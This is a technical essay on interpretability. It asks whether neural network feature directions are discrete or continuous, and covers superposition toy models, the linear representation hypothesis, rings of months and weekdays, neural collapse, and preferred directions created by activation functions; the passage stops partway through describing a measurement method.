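# The geometry of feature directions in neural networks: discrete or continuous

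## What the question is and which hypotheses compete

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, one list at each layer, and computes its output from them. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, treat each list as a point in a space of many dimensions and ask how the points are arranged. The points may lie mostly along a finite set of directions or cluster at a finite set of places, which would suggest that the network works with a fixed set of parts. They may instead spread along curves and surfaces, with no clear boundary between one meaning and the next. Or no direction may stand out at all. The question matters in practice because the sparse autoencoder, a common tool for analysing a network's internals, describes them with a finite list of directions even if the points are not arranged that way.

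### Basic terms

A layer with $d$ neurons produces $d$ numbers for each input. Together these form the activation vector $x$, a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, use the same construction for brains and artificial networks, and list lines, surfaces, trajectories, subspaces and clouds of points among the shapes that activity can form in this space. In transformers, the design behind today's language models, much of this research looks at the residual stream, which holds one such vector for each token (a word or a piece of one). The vector passes from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to it.

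A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and may use, such as a passage being in French. If the network encodes the strength of that property along one line in activation space, the feature direction is a unit vector $w$ along that line, and a feature of strength $a$ adds $aw$ to the activation vector. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to single words. "King" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as though one gender vector separated both pairs. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) think this discovery helped make the idea of linear representation prominent. They also report that the pattern held up unevenly. GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

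Researchers read a feature with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries fitted to predict the feature. They write a feature by steering, or changing the activation vector while the network is running, usually by adding a multiple of some direction. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers turned up a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and its answers shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

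Neuron axes are perpendicular by construction, but Bau Lab's course notes, *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, say that feature vectors in practice neither match individual neurons nor all meet at right angles. One explanation is that networks have more features than dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions holds only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a network with more than $d$ features has to represent some of them with directions that are not perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) named this arrangement superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The small networks they trained on synthetic data adopted it when features were sparse, meaning that few were active on any one input. Superposition causes interference, since a readout of one feature picks up traces of the others, and nonlinear steps have to filter these out.

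Many more directions can fit if small overlaps are tolerable. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Representational Capacity* (2026) gives a bound under which the number of directions in $d$ dimensions with all mutual cosines within about $\varepsilon$ of zero can grow as $\exp(\varepsilon^2 d/C)$, where $C$ is a constant. A dictionary is a finite set of feature directions whose sparse combinations reproduce the activation vectors. To look for one, researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE takes in an activation vector and assigns a strength to each of its many dictionary entries, or latents. All but a few strengths are zero, and the SAE rebuilds the vector from the latents with nonzero strengths.

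A rotation turns the whole space about its origin and preserves lengths and angles. If someone rotated every residual-stream vector and adjusted the weights that read and write it to match, the network's outputs would stay the same, up to some details of normalisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore describes the residual stream as a space with a non-privileged basis, meaning that no operation singles out the neuron axes (one per residual-stream unit) and features may lie along arbitrary directions. These axes need not be special, but other directions still could be. A distribution is isotropic only if every rotation leaves it unchanged, so that no direction is special.

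### Three senses of "discrete"

Much confusion in this area comes from applying the word "discrete" to different objects without saying which.

"Discrete" can describe the set of feature directions. If a network builds all its activation vectors from 50,000 directions, the set is discrete, however large, whereas it is continuous if every point on a circle is a meaningful direction. The word can also describe a feature's strength along its direction, which might be simply on or off, or might take any value, as when a film review is slightly or strongly favourable. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) separates presence-coding features from value-coding ones, which encode a concrete quantity, such as a coordinate, along a direction. Finally, "discrete" can describe the activation vectors themselves, if they form separate clusters with little or nothing between them.

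A model can be discrete in one of these senses and continuous in another. The usual picture behind SAEs is a finite set of directions with continuous strengths, which gives a continuum of states. If the strengths were purely on or off, the states would in principle be discrete, but forty independent features would already allow about a trillion combinations, too many for any realistic sample to reveal the clusters. Finding no clusters therefore doesn't rule out a finite set of directions. Some language models place the days of the week at seven points on a ring that also passes through everything in between, so finding a few sharp clusters doesn't rule out a continuous curve.

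### Five hypotheses about the shape

The simplest hypothesis is that activation vectors are isotropic:

$$x = r\,u,$$

where $u$ is a direction drawn uniformly from the unit sphere and $r$ is a length drawn independently of it. It is mainly useful as a baseline, the thing that a claim of structure has to beat.

The elliptical hypothesis adds an offset and lets the variance differ between directions:

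$$x = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2} z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix and $z$ is a vector of independent standard normal variables. The cloud is an ellipsoid, long in some directions and flat in others, with no arms or clumps. It is anisotropic, but its shape is not evidence of features. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found similarly unequal variances in the cloud of points formed by an SAE's dictionary entries. The variances along the principal axes followed a power law, which was steepest in the middle layers. The dictionary entries are learned directions, not activation vectors, so this finding describes how the dictionary is spread out and is only indirect evidence about the spread of activations.

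Under the sparse dictionary hypothesis,

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} a_i w_i + \text{noise},$$

where the $w_i$ come from a finite list of $n$ directions, the $a_i$ are strengths, and the active set $S$ is small and changes from input to input. Superposition is the case $n > d$. Sparsity does a lot of work in this formula. A sum of very many small independent contributions comes out close to a Gaussian, and then even a real dictionary would look elliptical from outside.

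Discrete states give

$$x = c_j + \text{noise}, \qquad j \in \{1, \dots, K\},$$

with $K$ cluster centres $c_j$. And for a feature manifold,

$$x = f(t) + \text{everything else},$$

where $t$ is the value of some feature, such as a date or a position in a line of text, and $f$ moves smoothly through activation space as $t$ changes. The word "manifold" is loose here. Chung and Abbott note that recorded neural activity often fails the mathematical definition, because of noise and because experiments sample only some of the possible inputs, so that what a researcher actually sees is a cloud of points. A curve that the data visit at a handful of values is hard to tell from a handful of clusters.

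Each hypothesis predicts different results for rotation, angles and perturbation (a small deliberate change to an activation vector). In the table, whitening means subtracting the mean and rescaling the principal axes to equal variance.

| Hypothesis | Rotating the activations | Angles between activation vectors | Perturbing an activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Leaves the distribution unchanged | Cosines scatter around 0 with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$ | Same average effect in every direction |
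| Elliptical | Changes the distribution, but no longer does so after whitening | One smooth hump, wider than $1/\sqrt{d}$ | Effect varies gradually with direction |
| Sparse dictionary | Changes the distribution, even after whitening | Higher cosines for pairs that share active entries | Larger effect along dictionary entries than beside them |
| Discrete states | Changes the distribution, even after whitening | Cosines pile up at a few values, one per pair of centres | Little effect inside a cluster, a jump at its border |
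| Feature manifold | Changes the distribution, even after whitening | Cosine varies gradually with the difference in value | Gradual change of value along the curve, a different response off it |

Rotation alone cannot distinguish between a dictionary, clusters and a manifold. The perturbation column also depends on the assumption that training has tuned the later layers to the distribution they receive. This may not hold, since a network could in principle have strongly clustered activations and later layers that are insensitive to the clusters.

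The hypotheses are not mutually exclusive. One formula, $x = \sum_i a_i f_i(t_i) + \text{noise}$, covers the structured cases. If every $f_i$ is constant, the formula describes a sparse dictionary. If also only one term is active at a time, always at the same strength, it describes discrete states. A network could use fixed directions for most of what it represents and curves for dates and numbers.

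### Why near-right angles are weak evidence

In high dimensions, perpendicular feature directions are almost no evidence that the network has given unrelated concepts separate axes, as a short calculation shows.

Let $u$ and $v$ be random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. Only the angle between them matters, so we can rotate the space until $v$ points along the first axis. The cosine of the angle is then the first coordinate of $u$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $u$ add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, which must be $1/d$. The cosine averages zero, so its standard deviation is exactly $1/\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 4{,}096$ this is 1/64, or about 0.016, and roughly two thirds of random pairs lie within 0.9 degrees of a right angle. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the same fact geometrically. If one vector is the north pole, almost the whole sphere lies near the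 equator in high dimensions.

Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived the distribution of the angle $\theta$ between random vectors in $d$ dimensions. Its density is proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{d-2}$, which approaches a normal curve around 90 degrees as $d$ grows. They propose comparing observed angles with this distribution as a test of spherical symmetry. They also derived a formula for the angle between the closest pair. A million random vectors in 4,096 dimensions form about 500 billion pairs, and by this formula the largest cosine is only about 0.11, an angle of roughly 84 degrees. A dictionary with a million entries could therefore have no visibly close pair and still be indistinguishable, by that measure, from random vectors.

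This problem has already affected published work. Park and colleagues reported that concepts which can vary independently, such as gender and language, have perpendicular directions under a specially derived inner product (the operation that defines lengths and angles). Lee and colleagues report that others later found random concepts to be nearly perpendicular too, and that whitening can produce this effect even when the concepts' meanings are not independent.

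Large cosines are more informative, but they also need care. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero if the vectors are isotropic. If their distribution is elliptical with mean zero, the standard deviation is roughly $\sqrt{\sum\lambda_i^2}\,/\sum\lambda_i$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal axes. If 100 axes carried all the variance equally, the standard deviation would be 0.1, and a cosine of 0.3 would be three standard deviations from zero, which is unusual but not astonishing. A nonzero mean makes large cosines even more likely because it shifts every vector in the same direction. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) describes the resulting anisotropy as a tendency of activations to crowd into a narrow cone.

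A network can also store features linearly without making them perpendicular. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the direction along which a network writes a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction along which a probe reads it, and two different features can have almost the same writing direction. Linear storage guarantees near-perpendicular features only if the writing and reading vectors also have lengths near 1. Angles also depend on the inner product, whereas linearity does not. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) observes that any invertible linear map turns lines into lines and $k$-dimensional subspaces into $k$-dimensional subspaces, though the angles between them may change completely.

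### The linear representation hypothesis and its strong form

Most of the debate about fixed directions concerns the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Elhage and colleagues popularized, the hypothesis is that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space, and several features at once as the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $W_i$ is its direction. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

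There are decent reasons to expect something like this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points to the many affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) inside a network, which can manipulate a feature along a line with little distortion. Layer normalisation, a step that rescales vectors, may also encourage it, because rescaling preserves the information in a vector's direction but not in its length. Linear probes and steering have also repeatedly worked for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and much else.

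*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an August 2024 essay by Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two readings that differ in how many of a network's features they cover. Smith calls a direction an "atom" and reserves "feature" for the concept it may represent. On the weak reading, some or many of the features that a network uses are atoms, while on the strong reading all or the vast majority are. Smith accepts the weak reading as well supported but argues that no number of successful examples establishes the strong one.

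The essay argues that an SAE can learn more atoms than the network uses. For example, a network might represent coloured shapes with three atoms for colour (red, blue, green) and three for shape (circle, triangle, square). An SAE with enough entries can instead learn nine atoms, one for each combination. This is even sparser, because each picture activates one entry instead of two. In the limit, an SAE could give every data point its own entry. This seems a good argument against trusting the number of atoms an SAE learns, but it isn't evidence against atoms themselves, since both lists are finite sets of directions. A footnote that Smith credits to Martin Wattenberg is more directly about geometry. It suggests that if features were tight clusters instead of perfect directions, an SAE might use extra entries for the more frequent clusters, and those entries would not necessarily mean anything.

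Smith's deeper objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system behaves as though it knows a rule without storing the rule in any one place. When the chess program AlphaZero ranks one move above another after a deep search, for example, no part smaller than the whole system may contain the reasons. Smith uses this example only to show that such knowledge is possible, and would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. A reader replied that current techniques cannot tell whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true but has atoms that people cannot interpret. Smith answered that a structure that clearly does a job but does not break down into directions would settle the question. As evidence against independent one-dimensional features, Smith cited the ring of weekdays that Engels, Michaud and colleagues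 describe in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024).

Chris Olah, a co-author of the toy-model paper, had already published a defence against that evidence in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that the paper's definition had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. He gave up one-dimensionality and kept linearity, which requires that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity correspond to scaling. A manifold can satisfy both requirements. Each point on it defines a ray from the origin, the feature at that value grows or fades along the ray, and the whole manifold shrinks to zero as the intensity does. Probes and steering vectors still make sense, because each picks out one ray. Olah also suggested that a model that places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday probably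 has a continuous feature rather than seven separate ones.

This reply keeps the word "linear" but gives up the finite dictionary, at least for such features, because the rays form an infinite, continuous family. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* offers a different defense, one that keeps the dictionary finite. It reports that ordered circles, like the one formed by the months, can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs features that are each one-dimensional and linear. A circle in the activations would then result from how features share space and would not prove that the feature itself has two dimensions. The paper also finds signs of value-coding features that may not be mathematically linear, so its support for the hypothesis is mixed.

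Opinion has since moved against the strong reading. Smith later thought that "is wrong" would have been a better title, but granted that it is easier to defend a version that treats atoms as the network's internal format without requiring people to understand each one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the claim that all features are linear, universal and disentangled directions "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings.

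The weak reading has the opposite problem of being impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues point out that any counterexample can be dismissed as not one of the "some" features. Results also depend heavily on how a researcher describes the feature. When Nanda and colleagues probed a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes classified pieces as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but as "mine" or "yours" with 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify the model, layer, feature and data, and whether it concerns formation or use. Formation means that some linear map $Wx + b$ recovers the feature with an average error below a stated tolerance. Use means that a specified intervention on the representation changes the output as it should.

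A claim in that form can be proved false, but it does not determine the shape. Seven weekdays evenly spaced on a ring pass the formation test, because a linear map can give each day the highest score at its own place on the ring. Seven perpendicular directions, or seven tight clusters around them, also pass.

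## How data and training tasks arrange feature directions

A network may learn to place the weekdays on a ring or along separate directions, depending on how often features occur, which ones occur together and what the training task rewards. Researchers can often calculate the arrangement for small models.

### The toy model of superposition

The network with which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition is simple enough to follow step by step. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W$ to get a shorter list $h = Wx$ of $m$ numbers, and column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$. It then rebuilds the input from $h$ using the transpose of the same matrix, a bias $b$ and a ReLU,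 a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Training minimises the squared error, with a weight $I_i$ for the importance of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

For a single feature, the reconstruction is

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference from other features.

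At every sparsity, a network trained without the ReLU keeps the $m$ most important features, in perpendicular directions, and ignores the rest. The smallest case, with two equally important features and one dimension, shows why the ReLU changes this. The network could use the dimension for the first feature and always output the average value for the second. The expected error is then the variance of the second feature, $p/3 - p^2/4$, where $p = 1 - S$ is the probability that a feature is active. The two features could also point in opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$. If only the first is active, at strength 0.8, then $h = 0.8$, the two outputs are 0.8 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.8) = 0$, and the reconstruction is perfect. The reconstruction has an error only when both features are active and partly cancel. With no bias, the expected error is $p^2/3$.

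The opposite directions therefore give a lower error than the alternative whenever $p$ is below 4/7. Their error is about a nineteenth of the alternative's at $p = 0.05$, and four times the alternative's when features are always active. Elhage and colleagues trained models of this size over a grid of sparsities and importances and found similarly abrupt switches between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension.

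With more features and dimensions, the same trade-off produces regular figures. At high sparsity, most inputs that matter for the loss have exactly one active feature. On those inputs, only positive overlaps $W_i \cdot W_j$ increase the loss, because the ReLU removes negative ones. When two features are active together, a negative overlap also increases the loss by reducing both outputs. If both features have strength 1, each comes out as 0.67 in a tetrahedron, 0.5 in a triangle and 0 in an antipodal pair (two opposite directions). As sparsity rises, features are active together less often, so the network can use tighter packings, which are further down this table.

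| Figure | Features | Dimensions | Cosines between features | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | Some positive, some negative | 3/8 |

The last column is a measure that Elhage and colleagues devised for the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

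$$D_i = \|W_i\|^2 \Big/ \sum_{j=1}^{n} (v_i \cdot W_j)^2.$$

Here $v_i$ is the unit vector in the direction of $W_i$. The numerator is large if the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how much all the features, including $i$ itself, overlap with that direction. In a pentagon of unit vectors, each feature has two others at 72 degrees, with cosine 0.309, and two at 144 degrees, with cosine −0.809. The denominator is $1 + 2(0.309)^2 + 2(0.809)^2 = 1 + 0.19 + 1.31 = 2.5$, so $D_i = 1/2.5 = 2/5$. The five values of $D_i$ add up to 2, the number of dimensions available.

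The pentagon is the first figure in the table with positive overlaps. An active feature makes each neighbour appear active at 31% of the active feature's strength, and training removes this false activation with a small negative bias and slightly longer vectors. In $m$ dimensions, at most $2m$ vectors can avoid positive overlaps, which is probably why antipodal pairs, with exactly two features per dimension, persist over a wide range of sparsities.

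Elhage and colleagues found these figures by training models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The features split into small groups, and their dimensionalities clustered at the fractions in the table. The groups lay in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so features interfered only with others in their own group. In a separate experiment with five features in two dimensions, the researchers made one feature rarer than the rest. The pentagon of features first stretched, then at some point collapsed into two antipodal pairs, and the model dropped the fifth feature.

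These figures give limited evidence about whether feature directions are discrete or continuous, because the synthetic data contain a finite list of features and the model could only have learned a finite set of directions. They show how a network can pack feature directions when the features are finite in number. As in the residual stream, the pentagon has no preferred orientation relative to the neuron axes, because rotating all the columns of $W$ together leaves $W^\top W$ unchanged.

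The assumptions behind the regular shapes don't hold in a language model. Features differ enormously in frequency and importance, they are correlated, and the network is trained to predict text, which doesn't require reconstructing every feature. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly specific to the toy model. I expect the general trade-off between sparsity and interference to carry over to real networks much better than the pentagons.

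### When features occur together

Elhage and colleagues relaxed the independence assumption by making some features always switch on together. When there was enough room, the trained models put these correlated features in perpendicular directions. With less room they put them side by side, and with less still they merged each pair $a$ and $b$ into a single direction for $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

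*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* replaces the synthetic inputs with real text. Each input records which of the 10,000 most frequent words (leaving out words such as "the") appear in a chunk of Wikipedia, and the network must compress and rebuild this list as before. The features are still known in advance, but they are now correlated in the way words are in natural language.

Interference can help when features are correlated. If "December" is in the chunk, "Christmas" is more likely to be there too, so a positive overlap between them pushes the reconstruction of "Christmas" in the right direction. Interference can even supply most of a feature's reconstructed value. Suppose twelve month features vary only within a plane, symmetrically, and the network has no ReLU. The best $W^\top W$ is then the projection onto that plane. Its diagonal entries add up to 2, so each is 1/6. The reconstruction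 is exact, even though only a sixth of each month's reconstructed value comes from the month itself and the other five sixths are interference.

The projection also needs smaller weights than filtering interference with a ReLU. Filtering requires a vector of length about 1 for each feature, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features, whereas for a projection they add up to the number of dimensions, which is smaller. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the projection.

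In a test with twelve synthetic features, correlated in a cycle like the months, the arrangement of the trained directions depended on the width of the network. With fewer than six dimensions, the directions formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed antipodal pairs, and with twelve, each direction was perpendicular to all the others. The data were the same throughout, so the correlations alone did not determine the shape.

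On the Wikipedia data, a network with 1,000 dimensions arranged the months in a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" and "summer" lying towards the months they occur with. A linear readout recovered the months almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$). Another text collection produced a ring of weekdays. Some words still needed filtering. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout worked for the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. As the number of dimensions grew, the months became perpendicular to one another while the Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern.

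The months here are by construction separate yes-or-no features, so their circle is not an irreducible two-dimensional feature (one that does not split into simpler parts). But the network only models word lists. Its input has no word order, and it uses the same matrix to write and read every feature, unlike a transformer. A small two-layer transformer developed the same circle, but it was trained to list the words seen so far, which is close to the original reconstruction task.

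### From co-occurrence to a ring

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain such circles mathematically. Their starting point is word embeddings, which depend only on how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together and $P_i$ the frequency of word $i$. The matrix

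$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

is positive for pairs that co-occur more often than chance. Earlier work had shown that common embedding methods approximately learn the eigenvectors of this matrix (the vectors that it only rescales), each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. To find the shape of a group of words, one therefore needs the eigenvectors of their part of the matrix.

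Karkada and colleagues worked this out for months, years and US states, but weekdays make a smaller example. If we number the days 0 to 6 and assume that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between days $i$ and $j$ around the week, the matrix has four values: $c_0$ for a day with itself, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ for days one, two and three apart. Monday's row is $(c_0, c_1, c_2, c_3, c_3, c_2, c_1)$, and every other row is the same list rotated. Such a matrix is called circulant.

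Now multiply it by a wave that goes round the week $k$ times, with value $\cos(2\pi kj/7)$ on day $j$. For any day $i$, the days $i+d$ and $i-d$ have the same coefficient $c_d$, and their values add up to $2\cos(2\pi kd/7)\cos(2\pi ki/7)$. The result is the original wave times a constant:

$$\sum_j M_{ij}\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{7} = \lambda_k \cos\frac{2\pi ki}{7}, \qquad \lambda_k = c_0 + 2\sum_{d=1}^{3} c_d\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{7}.$$

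The sine wave works in the same way and has the same eigenvalue. Apart from a constant vector, which disappears when we subtract the mean, the eigenvectors are therefore three pairs of sines and cosines. In the plane of the first pair, day $i$ has the coordinates

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_1}{7}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi i}{7}\right),$$

which are seven equally spaced points on a circle.

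Whether this circle stands out depends on the values of $c_0$ to $c_3$. With made-up values of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the three eigenvalues are 1.25, 0.44 and 0.20, and the first plane holds 66% of the variance. If all pairs of different days were equally associated, the three eigenvalues would be equal, and the days would be seven equidistant points in six dimensions, with no ring among their leading directions. A plot of the first sine and cosine would still show a ring, so a ring in a plane chosen in advance is poor evidence that the circle stands out.

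The calculation includes no time between Tuesday and Wednesday. It needs only seven separate tokens and a table of their co-occurrences to produce a ring, so a ring does not show that the network represents a continuous time of week. Researchers have to test the space between the days separately, by intervening on it.

A continuous variable may still underlie the text. When Karkada and colleagues removed all direct information about how the months co-occur with one another, the months' embeddings still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to words such as "ski" and "beach", which are more common at certain times of year and so link the months indirectly. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but number words, which have no season, did not work. When they treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates formed a closed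 curve. The process that generates the text therefore has a continuous variable, the time of year, but it is a further question whether a model represents that variable between the words it has seen.

The symmetry is only approximate in real text. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) found in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* that the distance between months in the yearly cycle accounts for 87% of the variation in their co-occurrences in a 17-million-word Wikipedia sample. The predicted positions still matched the embeddings with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels. They also extended the theory to other symmetries. It predicts a pair of interleaved circles for the major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, and a pattern of waves on a sphere for stars and other celestial objects. The sphere pattern appeared in five of the seven language models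 they examined.

The proofs apply to static embeddings, which give each word one vector, but in a language model a word's vector depends on context. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, "May" sits off the month circle when it appears alone, presumably because of its other meaning, and moves onto the circle when the prompt makes clear it is a month. Pairwise statistics explain a surprising amount of the geometry in such a model, but not how context changes it.

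### When the task sets the shape

Circles can also appear when the inputs have no useful correlations. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes a network trained to add integers modulo 113. Each pair of integers appeared only once, so no two were associated in the data, but the network still learned sines and cosines because they are useful for computing the sum. In a similar experiment, a network learned to say in which of eight compass directions one US city lies from another. Its embeddings contained a map, from which a linear probe recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on ($R^2 = 0.98$). Keeping only the coordinate directions reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%. This is much stronger evidence than a picture of a map because it shows that the network uses the coordinates.

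Classification instead tends to produce separate points. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho named a pattern neural collapse, which they found in the last layer of image classifiers trained beyond the point where they classify every training example correctly. The activation vectors of each class contract around the class mean, and the $C$ class means become equally distant from their common centre, with equal angles between them around it.

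The angle follows from symmetry. Let $u_1, \dots, u_C$ be the directions of the class means as seen from the centre. If the means are equally far from the centre, these unit vectors add up to zero. If every pair also has the same cosine $c$, then

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_i u_i\Big\|^2 = C + C(C-1)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

No arrangement with equal angles can spread the directions further apart, because a smaller $c$ would make the squared length negative. Two classes give an antipodal pair, three a triangle and four a tetrahedron. The toy model gives the same figures because all pairs of features are equivalent in it, as all pairs of classes are in this task. In such a classifier, the directions for seven weekday labels would have pairwise cosines of −1/6, so no day would be closer to its neighbours than to the other days.

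A language model's next-token prediction is formally a classification task, but most of the conditions for full neural collapse are missing. A simplex (the general name for these figures) with $C$ corners needs $C - 1$ dimensions. Gemma 2 2B has about 256,000 tokens but, as Karkada and colleagues note, only 2,304 dimensions, so at most 2,305 of its tokens could form one. The tokens also have very unequal frequencies. The same passage can continue in several ways, so a good model has to represent the probabilities of different continuations and cannot move every activation vector to the corner for one right answer. Even if there were room for all the tokens, the predicted cosine would be about −0.000004, which is indistinguishable in practice from a right angle.

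Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, studied how separate states form before the end of the network, where neural collapse occurs. Their network received two angles, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, each as a cosine and a sine, so the possible inputs form a continuous surface, a torus. Each angle counts as 1 on one half of its circle and 0 on the other, and the network had to output a logical function of the two bits, such as XOR (1 if exactly one of them is 1). The basic network had four hidden neurons.

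For every point on the torus, they calculated how far the hidden activation vector moves when one of the angles changes slightly. Formally this is the pullback metric, whose entries are

$$G_{ij} = \frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta_i} \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta_j},$$

where $z$ is the hidden activation vector. Where the entries on the diagonal are large, the network stretches the input surface, and where they are small it compresses it.

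After training, the hidden layer stretched the surface near the borders between 0 and 1 and compressed it elsewhere. A single neuron can show the same effect, for example one that computes $z = \tanh(3\sin\theta)$, where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. At the border, where $\theta = 0$, $z$ changes at a rate of 3 per radian. The rate falls to about 0.47 at 30 degrees and to zero at 90 degrees, so most angles end up near one of two values. This clustering comes partly from the flattening of tanh, the activation function, and partly from the task.

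In the output layer, the surface was stretched only at the borders where the final answer changes. With two hidden layers, the first turned the angles into bits and the second did the logic, whereas a network with one hidden layer mixed the two steps. The clusters never separated completely, because a network of this kind is a continuous function and maps an unbroken input surface to an unbroken set of states. A thin band of intermediate states therefore always connects the clusters, though a sample with few inputs near the border could easily miss this band.

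The result also depended on the initial weights and on noise in training. Networks with 100 hidden neurons and small initial weights learned compact representations that ignored irrelevant inputs, and they answered correctly on a part of the torus held out of training. With large initial weights, the networks learned the training examples but kept a high-dimensional, mostly random geometry and failed on the held-out part. Adding noise to the angles during training made the outputs change gradually across a border, closely following the probability that the true angle lay on either side.

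Brandon and colleagues show convincingly that a task with discrete answers can turn a continuous input into near-discrete states, at least in very small networks. The implications for language models are less clear, because their inputs are already discrete tokens, and for most of their features nobody knows what the underlying continuous variable is or where the task would divide it.

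## How activation functions and optimisers create preferred directions

The pentagon of features in the toy model could sit at any angle to the neuron axes, but in many trained networks activation vectors line up with those axes, even though neither the data nor the task involves them. Two ordinary parts of a network's design treat the axes differently from other directions: the activation function, which usually acts on each neuron separately, and the optimiser, the rule that turns the gradient of the loss into weight changes.

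### Functions with and without special axes

A function is equivariant to a transformation if applying the transformation before the function gives the same result as applying it after. An elementwise activation function $f$ applies the same scalar function $\varphi$ to every coordinate, so $f(x)_i = \varphi(x_i)$. It is therefore equivariant to any permutation matrix $P$, which reorders the coordinates: $f(Px) = Pf(x)$. But the equation $f(Rx) = Rf(x)$ usually fails when $R$ is a rotation.

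Elementwise tanh in two dimensions shows how an activation function can create preferred directions. It sends $(2, 0)$ to $(0.96, 0)$. Rotating the input by 45 degrees gives $(1.41, 1.41)$, which tanh sends to $(0.89, 0.89)$. This output has length 1.26, 30% longer than the output on the axis, although the two inputs have the same length. Tanh also rotates an input of length 2 from 30 degrees to 39 degrees, while inputs on an axis or a diagonal keep their direction.

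The isotropic version of tanh changes only the length:

$$f(x) = \tanh(\|x\|)\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

The function $\tanh(\|x\|)\,x/\|x\|$ agrees with elementwise tanh on the axes and differs from it everywhere else. Any function that commutes with all rotations and reflections has this form, possibly with another function of $\|x\|$ in place of $\tanh(\|x\|)$. The output must lie along $x$, because otherwise some reflection would change the output while leaving $x$ unchanged. The output's length can depend only on $\|x\|$, because a rotation can turn any vector into any other of the same length.

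### A cone that turns through privileged planes

It doesn't follow from any of this that the activations themselves will favour the axes. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, describes a way to check. The method takes in the activation vectors of one layer, a list of unit vectors that the activation function singles out (the privileged vectors) and a threshold $\varepsilon$. The steps are:

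1. Rescale every activation vector to length 1.
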